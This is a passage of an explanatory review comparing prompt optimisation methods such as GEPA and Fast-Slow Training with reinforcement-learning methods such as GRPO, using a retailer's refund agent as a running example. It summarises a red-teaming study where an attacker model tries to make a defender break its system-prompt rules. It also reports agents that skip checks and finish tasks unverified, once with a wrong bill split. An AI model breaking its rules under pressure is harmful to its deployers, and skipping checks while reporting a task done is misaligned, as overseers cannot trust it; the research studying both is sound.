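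The paper also reports that GEPA used "up to 35x fewer rollouts" (attempts at the task) than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 attempts GEPA took to find its best prompt, not the thousands it made afterwards. Over the whole budget, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO, which is still a large saving if every attempt calls a paid service or takes several minutes.

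Prompt optimisation can also make a system worse. A variant of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts scored 28.2 on IFBench, almost 9 points below the starting prompt. The IFBench test uses different rules from the training tasks, so a prompt fitted too closely to the training rules can fail on new ones.

### How strong was the GRPO baseline?

GEPA's lead would mean little if the GRPO runs had been set up badly. Agrawal and colleagues trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter with groups of 12 attempts, and tried several learning rates, KL penalties and gradient limits by hand. Their choice of layers and learning rate agrees with Schulman's later advice. They also trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so LoRA probably doesn't explain it.

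It is more doubtful that the runs were long enough. Each used 24,000 attempts, while the paper mentions recent GRPO projects that used up to hundreds of thousands. GRPO improved HotpotQA by one point in that time, and we can't tell from these scores whether a run five times as long would have caught up. The number of updates is also unclear. The paper says that the software accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. The weights changed only 25 times if these were 20 of the 500 training steps, or about 1,200 times if they were single attempts.

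More training might not have helped on every task. On IFBench, GRPO scored slightly below the first-draft prompt, even though the team used validation scores to decide when to stop training. This looks more like poor transfer to new rules than a run that ended too early.

The structure of the systems may also have favoured GEPA. HotpotQA and HoVer use several model calls per attempt. GRPO gets one final score, which doesn't show which calls helped, while GEPA can receive separate comments on each call. Both mathematics systems make a single call, and GRPO did better than GEPA on one and about as well on the other. But the number of calls can't be the whole explanation, because GEPA still did better in the simplified HoVer experiment, which trained a single call.

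The evidence is also limited because Qwen3 8B is a small model. A larger model might follow a long prompt better, which would help GEPA, but it might also succeed more often on hard tasks, which would give GRPO more to learn from. GEPA's average gain was larger on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini (12.2 points) than on Qwen3 8B (9.6 points), but the paper has no GRPO result for GPT-4.1 Mini.

The reflecting model adds little to the cost. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA called it between 17 and 90 times per task, at most 5% of the number of attempts, although each call includes several transcripts. All six GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total. However, the longer prompt raises the cost of every later request.

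A prompt also keeps much of its benefit when used with a different model. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points without any editing.

GEPA's lead author doesn't take these results to mean that optimised prompts generally beat reinforcement learning. He co-wrote *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and Agrawal, 2026), which states that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights.

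### Does text teach more per attempt than a score?

Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's efficiency to the information in each attempt. According to Schulman, a pass/fail score gives RL at most one bit of information per attempt, so 24,000 attempts give at most 3 kilobytes. A transcript can show which step went wrong. A language model can then use its existing knowledge of searching or refunds to suggest a remedy, so one failure can be enough to produce a useful rule.

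The attempt counts fit this explanation. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after 243 to 1,179 attempts, depending on the task, and used most of them only to compare prompts. On four of the tasks, it needed 102, 32, 6 and 179 attempts on training examples.

However, GRPO received only the score, while GEPA also received feedback in text. On HotpotQA and HoVer, this feedback listed the relevant articles that the system had failed to find. On IFBench, it described the rules that the answer had broken. The experiment therefore changed both the kind of feedback and whether the prompt or the model's weights were updated.

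Results from other prompt optimisers suggest that learning from text explains only part of GEPA's lead. MIPROv2, an older optimiser, tests combinations of instructions and worked examples and chooses between them by score. On the four non-mathematical tasks it averaged 55.1 on Qwen3 8B, against 51.1 for GRPO. The version of GEPA that always rewrote its best prompt averaged 54.9, so reading transcripts gave it no advantage over MIPROv2. GEPA reached 61.3 only when it combined transcripts with Pareto selection. A prompt search could therefore beat these GRPO runs without written feedback, and choosing well which prompt to rewrite mattered as much as the text.

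Written feedback can also train weights. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task where Qwen3-8B must obey several rules in its system prompt while another model tries to make it break them. The attacker gets up to three tries per scenario and learns from the results. Qwen3-8B went through 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20, and the team averaged nine trials of each method.

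One method, SDPO, uses feedback to update the model's weights. After each attempt, a slowly updated copy of the model is given the feedback, for example that the message was an attack and that the system's rules take priority. Training then moves the model's token probabilities towards those of the copy. The comparison also included PPO and REINFORCE++, which train on the score alone, and a model with fixed weights whose prompt included a log of earlier attacks and feedback. GRPO could not be used because it needs several attempts at the same scenario, and each scenario came up only once.

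| Method | Final success across all scenarios | Success on blocks not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – |
| Log of feedback in the prompt | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 61.2% |

All three kinds of training beat the log, so changing the weights clearly worked better here than that kind of prompt. But the log was not an optimised prompt. It held up to 20,000 tokens of past attacks and comments, and the software dropped the oldest entries when the log was full. GEPA would have tried to turn those records into a few general instructions and tested them, but nobody knows how well that would have worked here.

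Fallah and colleagues argue that examples can't help the defender much, because an attacker needs only one weakness while the defender has to obey every rule, and each scenario brings a new combination of rules. It also seems important that the defender already had the rules in its prompt but failed to follow them under pressure, a problem that more text may do little to fix.

SDPO's large lead over methods that used only scores supports the idea that models learn more per attempt from written feedback. It also weakens the case for prompts, because it shows that training can put the lessons from that feedback into a model's weights. An organisation whose grader can explain failures can train the model on those explanations instead of adding the lessons to a prompt.

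Even a plain log of past attempts, kept in the prompt, can work well when tasks share facts about their environment. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) found that agents working repeatedly in the same environment gained more from such a log than from GRPO, although the two together did best.

### When does a better prompt show up in the scores?

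A prompt optimiser has to be able to tell a good prompt from a bad one. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when it can. Suppose N prompts each get M attempts at the same task, and prompt n succeeds with probability pₙ. The measured scores will differ partly because the prompts differ and partly by luck. On average, the variance of the scores is

(N − 1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

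where p̄ is the average success rate. The first term is the luck, which shrinks with more attempts. The second is the real difference between the prompts, which is what the optimiser needs to see.

If two prompts have success rates of 20% and 80%, then with one attempt each, the luck term is 0.08 and the real-difference term is 0.09, so even a few attempts will usually reveal the better prompt. If the rates are 45% and 55%, the luck term is 0.124 and the real-difference term is 0.0025, so each prompt would need about 50 attempts just to make the two terms equal.

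IFBench resembles the first case and AIME the second. When Gao and colleagues ran 16 different prompts on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the choice of prompt mattered more than luck on IFBench, while luck dominated on AIME. Accordingly, optimising the prompt with GEPA raised the model's IFBench score from 35.0 to 39.1, but its AIME 2025 score went from 47.0 to 46.9. A second prompt optimiser, which used RL to train a model to write prompts, had almost the same results.

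The original GEPA paper reported a gain on AIME with Qwen3 8B, from 27.3% to 32.0%. That is seven more correct answers out of 150, whereas *p1* averages 64 answers to each question. The gain may have been luck, although the two papers also used different models.

Adding training questions can make it harder to tell which prompt is better. If one prompt helps with geometry and another helps with algebra, their average scores on a mixed set will be similar. This happened on AIME, where different prompts worked better on different questions. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others, so adding questions didn't cause this problem.

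Gao and colleagues propose a remedy, also called p1, that trains the prompt-writing model on only the few questions where the choice of prompt matters most. After training on two AIME questions from 2024, the model produced a prompt that raised the score on AIME 2025 by 7 points, to 54.0. That prompt instructed the model answering the questions to think aloud at length, including doubts and dead ends. GEPA's prompt instead contained notes on particular kinds of geometry problem from the training set, and these notes were little use on new questions.

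The method is sensitive to the choice of questions. A different pair gave a gain of 3 points, and a single question made the result 2 points worse than no optimisation. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.4 points. On IFBench, filtering the questions gave worse results than using all of them. So although the gain on AIME is real for one model, a company couldn't count on getting it.

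Although *p1* doesn't compare prompts with weight training, its formula helps explain why GRPO did relatively well on AIME. The luck term depends on p(1 − p), which is also the variance within a GRPO group when the reward is pass or fail. GRPO therefore learns from the same variation that hides the difference between two prompts, provided the successful attempts share something the model can repeat.

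### What happens when the job changes?

All these comparisons measure how well a method learns one job. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) instead tested eight methods on a sequence of jobs under one protocol. Qwen3-8B learned to use tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each.

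GEPA learned fastest in the finance stage, improving accuracy by almost 40%, but it had lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the model while keeping it close to its previous version, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

The protocol partly caused this forgetting, because it carried one prompt from stage to stage and let GEPA keep rewriting it. The grader also gave no credit for answers in the wrong format, and each job had its own format, so a prompt rewritten for biology could easily break the format of the finance answers. A company with three jobs could keep a separate prompt for each. The result matters more for a single assistant that must handle every kind of request with the same instructions.

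Another experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored best on changed facts by writing new facts into the prompt, but the model's scores on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO improved less on changed facts but did not cause this drop. However, many of the changes were only formatting edits. In a cleaned-up version of the test, the trade-off between changed and unchanged facts largely disappeared, and GRPO had the largest overall benefit.

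GRPO did badly when the reward was mostly noise. In a third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A right answer often depends more on luck than on good reasoning, so GRPO may reinforce bad reasoning that happened to lead to a right answer. After GRPO training, the model's accuracy fell on both past and future years. GEPA did no better on future years, and its prompts filled up with generic advice on financial analysis.

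These training runs were very short, with about 16 updates per stage, and each test set had between 50 and 128 questions. The results are reasonable evidence about how the methods fail, but weak evidence about how well GRPO could perform with a normal amount of training.

### Which tasks favour which side?

Prompts work best when the model lacks information that someone could write down and that helps with most requests. In HotpotQA, the missing information was the purpose of the second search, and a page of advice fixed much of the problem. A prompt is an even better choice if attempts are expensive, there are only a hundred or so examples, or the organisation expects to change models soon.

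RL is more likely to beat an optimised prompt when the model already has the right instructions but follows them only some of the time. It also suits jobs where different requests call for different approaches, so no single addition to the prompt helps with all of them. In either case, RL needs a reliable grader and enough cheap attempts to learn from. AIME and the adversarial rules task both fit this description, although GRPO's lead on AIME was small and nobody has tried an optimised prompt on the adversarial task.

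Before paying for a training run, the retailer can test which description fits its refund agent by writing ten quite different prompts and running each one 20 times on the same 30 cases. If some prompts clearly score higher than others, a prompt optimiser could help. If all ten score about the same, and the agent gets the same cases right on some attempts and wrong on others, RL is more promising. Cases that fail every time under every prompt may need a better tool, a stronger model or some example answers first.

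If the transcripts show that the agent keeps counting the return period from the wrong date, the retailer should correct the prompt. If the prompt already forbids refunds after 30 days and the agent still grants them to customers who insist, rewording it is worth one more try, but training is more likely to solve the problem.

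## Do prompt changes and training work better together?

A trained model still needs a prompt, so a company that pays for training can still optimise its prompts. The retailer's refund agent has a system prompt before, during and after its RL run, and the retailer could improve that prompt at any of those times.

If φ stands for the text that the company can edit, the joint problem is to choose the weights θ and the text φ together:

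maximise J(θ, φ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the tasks and y from π_θ(· | x, φ)

RL normally changes only θ, and prompt optimisation only φ. A perfect search over both could never do worse than a search over one, since it could leave the other unchanged. But real searches have limited budgets, and the choices of θ and φ affect each other. *Co-Harness* (2026), which treats the whole harness as φ, points out that testing any change to it requires full attempts at the task, and that new weights alter which further changes are worth making. Researchers therefore usually alternate, improving one while holding the other fixed.

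*Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) introduced this alternation. Its prompt optimiser chose worked examples from the model's own successful attempts, and its training was SFT on such attempts, not RL. Across three tasks and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, some combination of the two methods scored best in 7 of 9 cases. In the other two, both with Llama 3 8B, the strongest of the three models, prompt optimisation alone did slightly better. With Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, training alone raised accuracy from 17.2% to 22.9%, and optimising the prompt alone raised it to 33.8%. Optimising the prompt, training, and then optimising the prompt again raised it to 37.6%, with most of the gain coming from the prompt.

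### How Fast-Slow Training works

Tiwari and colleagues used RL instead of the imitation step and GEPA instead of choosing examples. They call the method Fast-Slow Training (FST) because a prompt can change quickly while weights change slowly.

In the main experiments, each cycle starts with the tasks for the next six RL updates. GEPA uses some or all of these tasks to improve the current prompts. The latest version of the model attempts the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 suggests edits to the prompts. GEPA then returns four or eight prompts that do well on different tasks. In the RL stage, the model attempts each task eight times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts, and RL compares all eight rewards as one group. After six updates, GEPA starts again from the current prompts.

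Suppose the retailer's model attempts a refund case once with each of eight prompts. If some attempts succeed, the training update makes each of those more likely under the prompt that produced it. Using different prompts also makes the attempts more varied, so a case that would have produced eight identical failures under one prompt may produce a success under another.

Combining prompt changes with training can matter a lot when the model almost never succeeds, as in a path-finding puzzle where 25 branches leave the starting point and only one leads to the goal. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 50 puzzles in 16 attempts each. With RL alone, its score stayed near zero for about 250 updates. With FST, it began solving puzzles after about 50 updates. GEPA identified where failed routes went wrong and wrote advice that helped the model solve a few puzzles, which gave RL successes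 to reinforce.

### Faster learning and higher scores

The main comparison used Qwen3-8B on CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of a Python function, and on HoVer-hard, a harder version of the HoVer claim-checking task. For competition mathematics, the team fine-tuned its own version of the 8B base model because the public version already did too well.

| Task | Reduction in steps to reach RL's best score | Fitted ceiling, RL | Fitted ceiling, FST |
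|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 3.0 times | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| HoVer-hard | 3.0 times | 17.3% | 25.0% |

Each FST step takes more computation than an RL step because GEPA makes its own attempts. Even counting these, FST needed 51% fewer attempts than RL to reach the same accuracy on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, but only 16% fewer on mathematics. On CodeIO, FST needed a third as many steps, but each took twice as long, so it saved only about a third of the time. Reusing GEPA's attempts in the RL stage can offset some of the extra computation. The calls to GPT-5.2 cost less than $10 per run.

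The ceilings are less certain than the step counts because Tiwari and colleagues estimated them by fitting an S-shaped curve to each run's scores and projecting where it would level off. In a separate comparison of measured scores, FST reached 43.7% on CodeIO against 41.4% for RL, and 22.9% on HoVer-hard against 19.7%. Those gaps are about half as large as the fitted ones. RL's 19.7% on HoVer-hard is also above its estimated ceiling of 17.3%, so an advantage of two or three points is a safer estimate than seven.

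The gain also depends on how GEPA runs. With its original settings, which keep one prompt and allow complete rewrites, FST did only 0.2 points better than RL on CodeIO. Keeping eight prompts and making small edits increased the lead to 3.2 points. Running GEPA less often reduced accuracy, presumably because the prompts no longer suited the changed model.

### Optimising the prompt only before or after RL

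The simpler approach of optimising the prompt once and then training the model with it gave no lasting benefit. GEPA raised the untrained model's accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2% on CodeIO and from 2.6% to 10.1% on HoVer-hard. But after RL, models that started with these better prompts scored 41.5% and 19.3%, almost exactly the same as models trained with the original prompts. RL apparently taught the model whatever the better prompt had supplied. Giving GEPA as large a budget before training as FST used throughout a run made no difference either.

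Optimising the prompt after RL worked better. On HoVer-hard, under a slightly different test, RL alone scored 16.4%, RL followed by GEPA scored 19.3%, and FST scored 21.2%. The retailer could therefore get more than half of FST's advantage by running a prompt optimiser on the finished model, without changing the training software. The share would be smaller on a task like CodeIO, where the three scores were 38.1%, 39.3% and 43.1%.

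FST's weights also depend heavily on the prompts they were trained with. On CodeIO, they scored 25.1% with the original prompt, compared with 38.1% for ordinary RL. On HoVer-hard, replacing FST's prompt with one that GEPA had optimised for the untrained model lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%. A company using this method would have to store the weights and prompt together and retest them after any prompt edit, because even a minor one could undo much of the training.

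### Drift and later learning

Because the prompt carries part of what the system learns, the weights may not have to change as much. At the same reward, models trained with FST had up to 70% less KL divergence from the base model than those trained with RL. The reduction appeared on CodeIO, HoVer and a set of physics questions, but on mathematics the divergence was about the same for both methods. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuned mathematics model benefited little from the prompts because it was worse at following instructions.

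They also tested whether training on one task makes it harder to learn another. They trained models on mathematics with RL or FST, then trained both on HoVer-hard with ordinary RL. The model that had started with RL fell to about 0% within 40 updates and stayed there for the rest of the 400-update test. The FST model learned almost as well as one with no earlier training. When the first task was physics, the difference was much smaller, with final scores of 19.9% and 24.2%.

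Smaller weight changes don't explain very well why FST's model could still learn, because the most dramatic result came after mathematics, the one task on which FST didn't reduce drift at a given reward. Another experiment trained a single model on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in turn, for 200 updates each. Ordinary RL got stuck on CodeIO and finished at 20.4%. Adding a KL penalty to limit drift gave 20.2%, and mixing in examples from the earlier task gave 19.1%. Optimising the prompt once at the start of the CodeIO stage raised the result to 34.2%, and FST reached 40.6%. All of these versions kept their HoVer scores, so forgetting wasn't the problem. A prompt suited to the new task seems to have helped the model start learning again.

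RL doesn't always get stuck like this. On a sequence of six short puzzles, ordinary RL learned every one, though FST finished an average of 4.5 points higher, mostly because of a 20-point lead on one puzzle. A retailer that plans to train the same model on refunds and later on deliveries should test whether it gets stuck, and try a new prompt before concluding that the weights are the cause.

### Adding past attempts to the prompt

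FST repeatedly rewrites a set of instructions. Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and UC San Diego, instead kept transcripts of past attempts in the prompt. Their Qwen3.5-9B agents worked on 109 tasks in four environments, fixing issues in a code repository, organising files through an app's interface, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing database queries.

The agent received the tasks one at a time. It made 16 attempts at each, and the researchers scored these before the agent could learn from them. The agent then made more attempts at the same task, and could use what it learned from both rounds on later tasks. The score therefore measures whether experience with one task helps with the next, and it includes the early tasks, when the agent had learned almost nothing.

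The table shows success rates for the best way of choosing transcripts, which was to keep one successful attempt per task until the space was full.

| Environment | No adaptation | GRPO alone | Transcripts alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Files | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
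| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

GRPO added 8.2 points by itself but only 2.2 on top of the transcripts, and the combination did worse than transcripts alone on the file tasks. The two averages behind the 2.2-point gain have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The other ways of choosing transcripts give stronger evidence for combining the two methods, because adding GRPO raised the average under all four. It helped most, by 6.3 points, when the prompt also included failed attempts and the agent stopped adding transcripts once the space was full.

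GRPO also trained on only 32 attempts per task, or about 700 in each of the three smaller environments, compared with 24,000 in the original GEPA experiments. The database environment had twice as many tasks as the others and was the only one where GRPO alone did slightly better than the best transcripts. Longer training might therefore make GRPO more competitive, although the database environment differed in other ways too.

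#### Why the agents skipped checks

With the transcripts, the agents didn't have to rediscover how each environment worked, so they read less code, looked up fewer instructions for the apps and spent less time surveying the laboratory. But they also started to skip steps the current task still needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted a repair without running a query to check that it worked. Familiar examples that show how the database is organised still can't show whether a new query gives the right answer.

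Adding GRPO brought back many of these checks while keeping most of the time savings. On the database tasks, the share of attempts with a test query first fell, as it had with transcripts alone, then recovered as training continued. Agents with both kinds of adaptation were also more likely to rerun tests after editing code and to inspect the result after changing data in an app.

In one example, an agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. With transcripts alone, one attempt asked three roommates for $31.25 each and finished without checking. With GRPO added, the corresponding attempt calculated the correct share of $29.75, sent the requests and read them back before finishing. The agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts at this task with transcripts alone, and in all 16 with both.

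GRPO reinforces habits that are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, so it could restore a useful check that the prompt's examples leave out. But the researchers didn't force agents to check or prevent them from checking, so they can't say how much the checks contributed to the higher scores. In one of their database examples, agents with both prompt changes and training ran a query every time but succeeded in only 2 of 16 attempts.

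SDPO, which worked so well with written feedback in the adversarial rules task, did not have the same effect. By itself it scored 27.1%, slightly below no adaptation. Adding it to transcripts raised the average under two of the selection methods and lowered it under the other two. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that SDPO's teaching copy, which also learns from its prompt, may take the same shortcuts and pass them on. SDPO also made only three updates per task, compared with eight for GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

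### When one side limits the other

The best place to start depends on what is causing the failures. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) alternated training with a search over harness code, including prompts, the handling of tool results and the rules for when to stop. They trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, as Soylu and colleagues did.

On search questions, improving the harness alone matched the best result from training alone with about 6% as many attempts. The main problem was finding the right documents, and new code for processing the model's searches raised the share of attempts that found one from 27% to 61%. On competition mathematics, changing the harness alone reached only 0.4%, while training reached 15.4%. The untrained model usually rambled until it ran out of space, before giving an answer, and changes to the harness couldn't prevent this. After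 a small amount of training, searching for a better harness began to help on mathematics too.

Alternating between training and harness search beat either one alone by at least 7.7 points on search, mathematics and chess puzzles. Alternating in short phases also worked better than completing all the training and then all the harness search. However, alternating training with changes to prompts only did worse on search than either training or harness search alone. These experiments used models with only 2 or 4 billion parameters. The reported scores are each method's best on the test set during the run, so they are all somewhat higher than they would be on new questions.

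Alternation can also sharply reduce performance. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, trained one 9-billion-parameter model to do household tasks in a text simulation and another to write its harness. When they trained the two models in long alternating phases, the success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%.

To investigate, they ran an earlier and a later version of the task model with and without the same harness. The harness lowered the earlier version's score by 4 points and the later version's by 17, so it suited the later version less well. But even without the harness, the later version scored 34.5 points lower than the earlier one. In one attempt, a bug prevented the harness from recording that the later version had cleaned a sponge, so the harness kept sending it back to clean the sponge until it ran out of turns. Without the harness, it finished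 the task in 14 turns. Training on attempts like these could also teach the model bad habits, which would help explain its decline.

Updating both models from the same attempts avoided the collapse, but without further coordination the pair reached only 88.5%, slightly below the 89.5% from training the task model alone. Several adjustments raised the result to 97.0%, including updating the task model more often and giving the networks that estimate expected rewards information about the current pairing. So a company could spend more on joint adaptation than on ordinary training and get a worse agent. If it alternates, it should keep the phases short and save working pairs of weights and harness so it can go back to one.

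### Training a model to write prompts

RL can also improve prompts for a model whose weights never change. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3.5-9B receives ten questions, gpt-oss-20b's answers and whether each answer was correct. It then writes a new prompt, and its reward is gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the same ten questions with that prompt. After training, a company can use the finished prompt without running Qwen3.5-9B again.

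The researchers trained a separate prompt writer for each of three benchmarks. On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, the trained writer's prompts gave an average accuracy of 51.6%, compared with 44.8% for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for prompts by Claude Opus 5. The trained writer also led on a set of hard reasoning problems, with 27.5% compared with 23.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.2% for Claude Opus 5. On a planning benchmark, it scored 46.6%, below GEPA's 50.8% and Claude Opus 5's 58.1%.

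The trained writer had an advantage over the two frontier models because it had made 12,800 practice attempts at writing a prompt for each benchmark, while the frontier models saw only ten examples at a time. Some of what it learned was probably specific to those benchmarks. Still, the writers matched Claude Opus 5 on a logic benchmark they had never trained on, and their prompts helped closed models and a model six times larger than gpt-oss-20b.

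This method lets a company use RL even when its preferred model isn't available for training. The company only needs to send that model questions and grade the answers, and it deploys a prompt that its staff can read. The practice attempts could be expensive, though. Testing each prompt on ten questions takes up to 128,000 answers from the preferred model, even with only one answer per question.

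### Would larger models benefit as much?

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) used the 12-billion-parameter model and improved an agent's harness and weights from the agent's own logs, but it tested only two domains. The largest model in a joint-adaptation experiment had 32 billion parameters, compared with a trillion for the largest model on Tinker.

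That experiment ran FST on HoVer-hard with Qwen3-32B. FST reached RL's best score in half as many steps, with 78% less KL divergence at the same reward. Its fitted ceiling was 2.4 points above RL's, compared with 2.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model under the same settings, so the benefit didn't shrink. However, the best measured scores for FST and RL were only 1.3 points apart. Both model sizes also started at 2.6%, so the task was just as hard for the larger model, and the result is little evidence of how FST would affect models that can already do a task fairly well.

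Stronger models might gain less. Many of the instructions that GEPA wrote for the 8-billion-parameter model were reminders, such as to use exact article titles or not to invent numbers, and a stronger model may need fewer of them. GEPA used GPT-5.2 to write these prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.2's knowledge. A company training one of the strongest models available can't get such help from a stronger model. The Apple study doesn't have this problem, since its agents learned only from their own attempts.

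On the other hand, larger models may be better at following long prompts and using past examples. FST's prompts added almost nothing on mathematics, where the model followed instructions poorly, so a model that follows instructions better could benefit more from combining the two methods.

Larger models will probably still need prompts matched to their weights, because RL always trains a model under some prompt or set of prompts. The size of the gain is much harder to predict. The retailer should run a prompt optimiser on its finished model, which costs little, and consider full alternation only if a few extra points would justify the added complexity. It should also test a frontier model with a good prompt on the same cases, since none of these studies compares one with a small, jointly adapted model.

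## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

RL works by making successful attempts more common, so it may only make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do. If so, a company might get the same result with a better prompt, or by running the original model several times and keeping the best answer. Neither would replace training that teaches the model to do something it couldn't do at all.

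### One attempt or many

Researchers study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. For a set of tasks, researchers average pass@k across the tasks.

Training can raise pass@1 without raising pass@16. Suppose the retailer's agent starts with a 10% chance of success on each of ten difficult refund cases. Training raises that to 90% on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 72%, while pass@16 falls from 81% to 80%. The trained agent is far more useful, but the untrained agent could have solved the same eight cases with enough attempts, along with the two that the trained agent now always fails.

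The retailer should care mostly about pass@1, because its agent has only one chance to issue the right refund. A company that can check answers automatically, for example by running tests on code, could use repeated attempts instead of training.

### The evidence against new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after RL. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and made up to 1,024 attempts at a problem.

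The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

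A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

Unlike RL, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the score at both small and large numbers of attempts, so the base model's limit wasn't simply due to its size. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer RL runs, or RL on tasks with many rounds of tool use, would also expand what a model can solve.

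### Gains hidden by losses

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern but interpreted it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5% | 76.2% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 96.2% |
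| After training | 77.5% | 81.7% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 93.0% |

The trained model succeeded slightly more often with one attempt than the untrained model did with two, but its lead was gone by the time each had eight attempts.

The drop at 256 attempts is the net result of changes in both directions. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. Some of this change is probably chance, since a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in only about half of 256-attempt tests.

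Their explanation is that most updates can't improve pass@256, because a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem mainly narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can eliminate rare solutions to other problems. When the team updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt fails, so the team used a form of RL that still makes those failed attempts less likely.

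Stopping earlier would have avoided much of the loss. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A company that relies on repeated attempts should measure pass@k at the number of attempts it uses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also recommends listing the problems that the base model solved but the trained model did not.

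### When RL does expand what a model can solve

Nobody knows exactly what data commercial models were pre-trained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. But when they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on longer ones.

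This may explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, so RL had less to add.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL can teach new skills by combining old ones. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested when this works, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly through SFT but solved none of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts per problem.

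RL did not improve two of the models, while the third reached 48%. Before RL, the third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so RL had some correct solutions to reinforce. The other two needed examples that combined the operations. After SFT on 100 of these examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of the test problems on the first attempt, and RL raised this to 45%. RL also raised the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 18% to 48%, so RL did more than make existing successes more frequent.

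A company can provide those first successes itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran three rounds of training. Each round used SFT on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, then RL. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher. Cai and colleagues also cite ProRL, an earlier project, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL without a teacher can expand what a model solves.

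#### What counts as new

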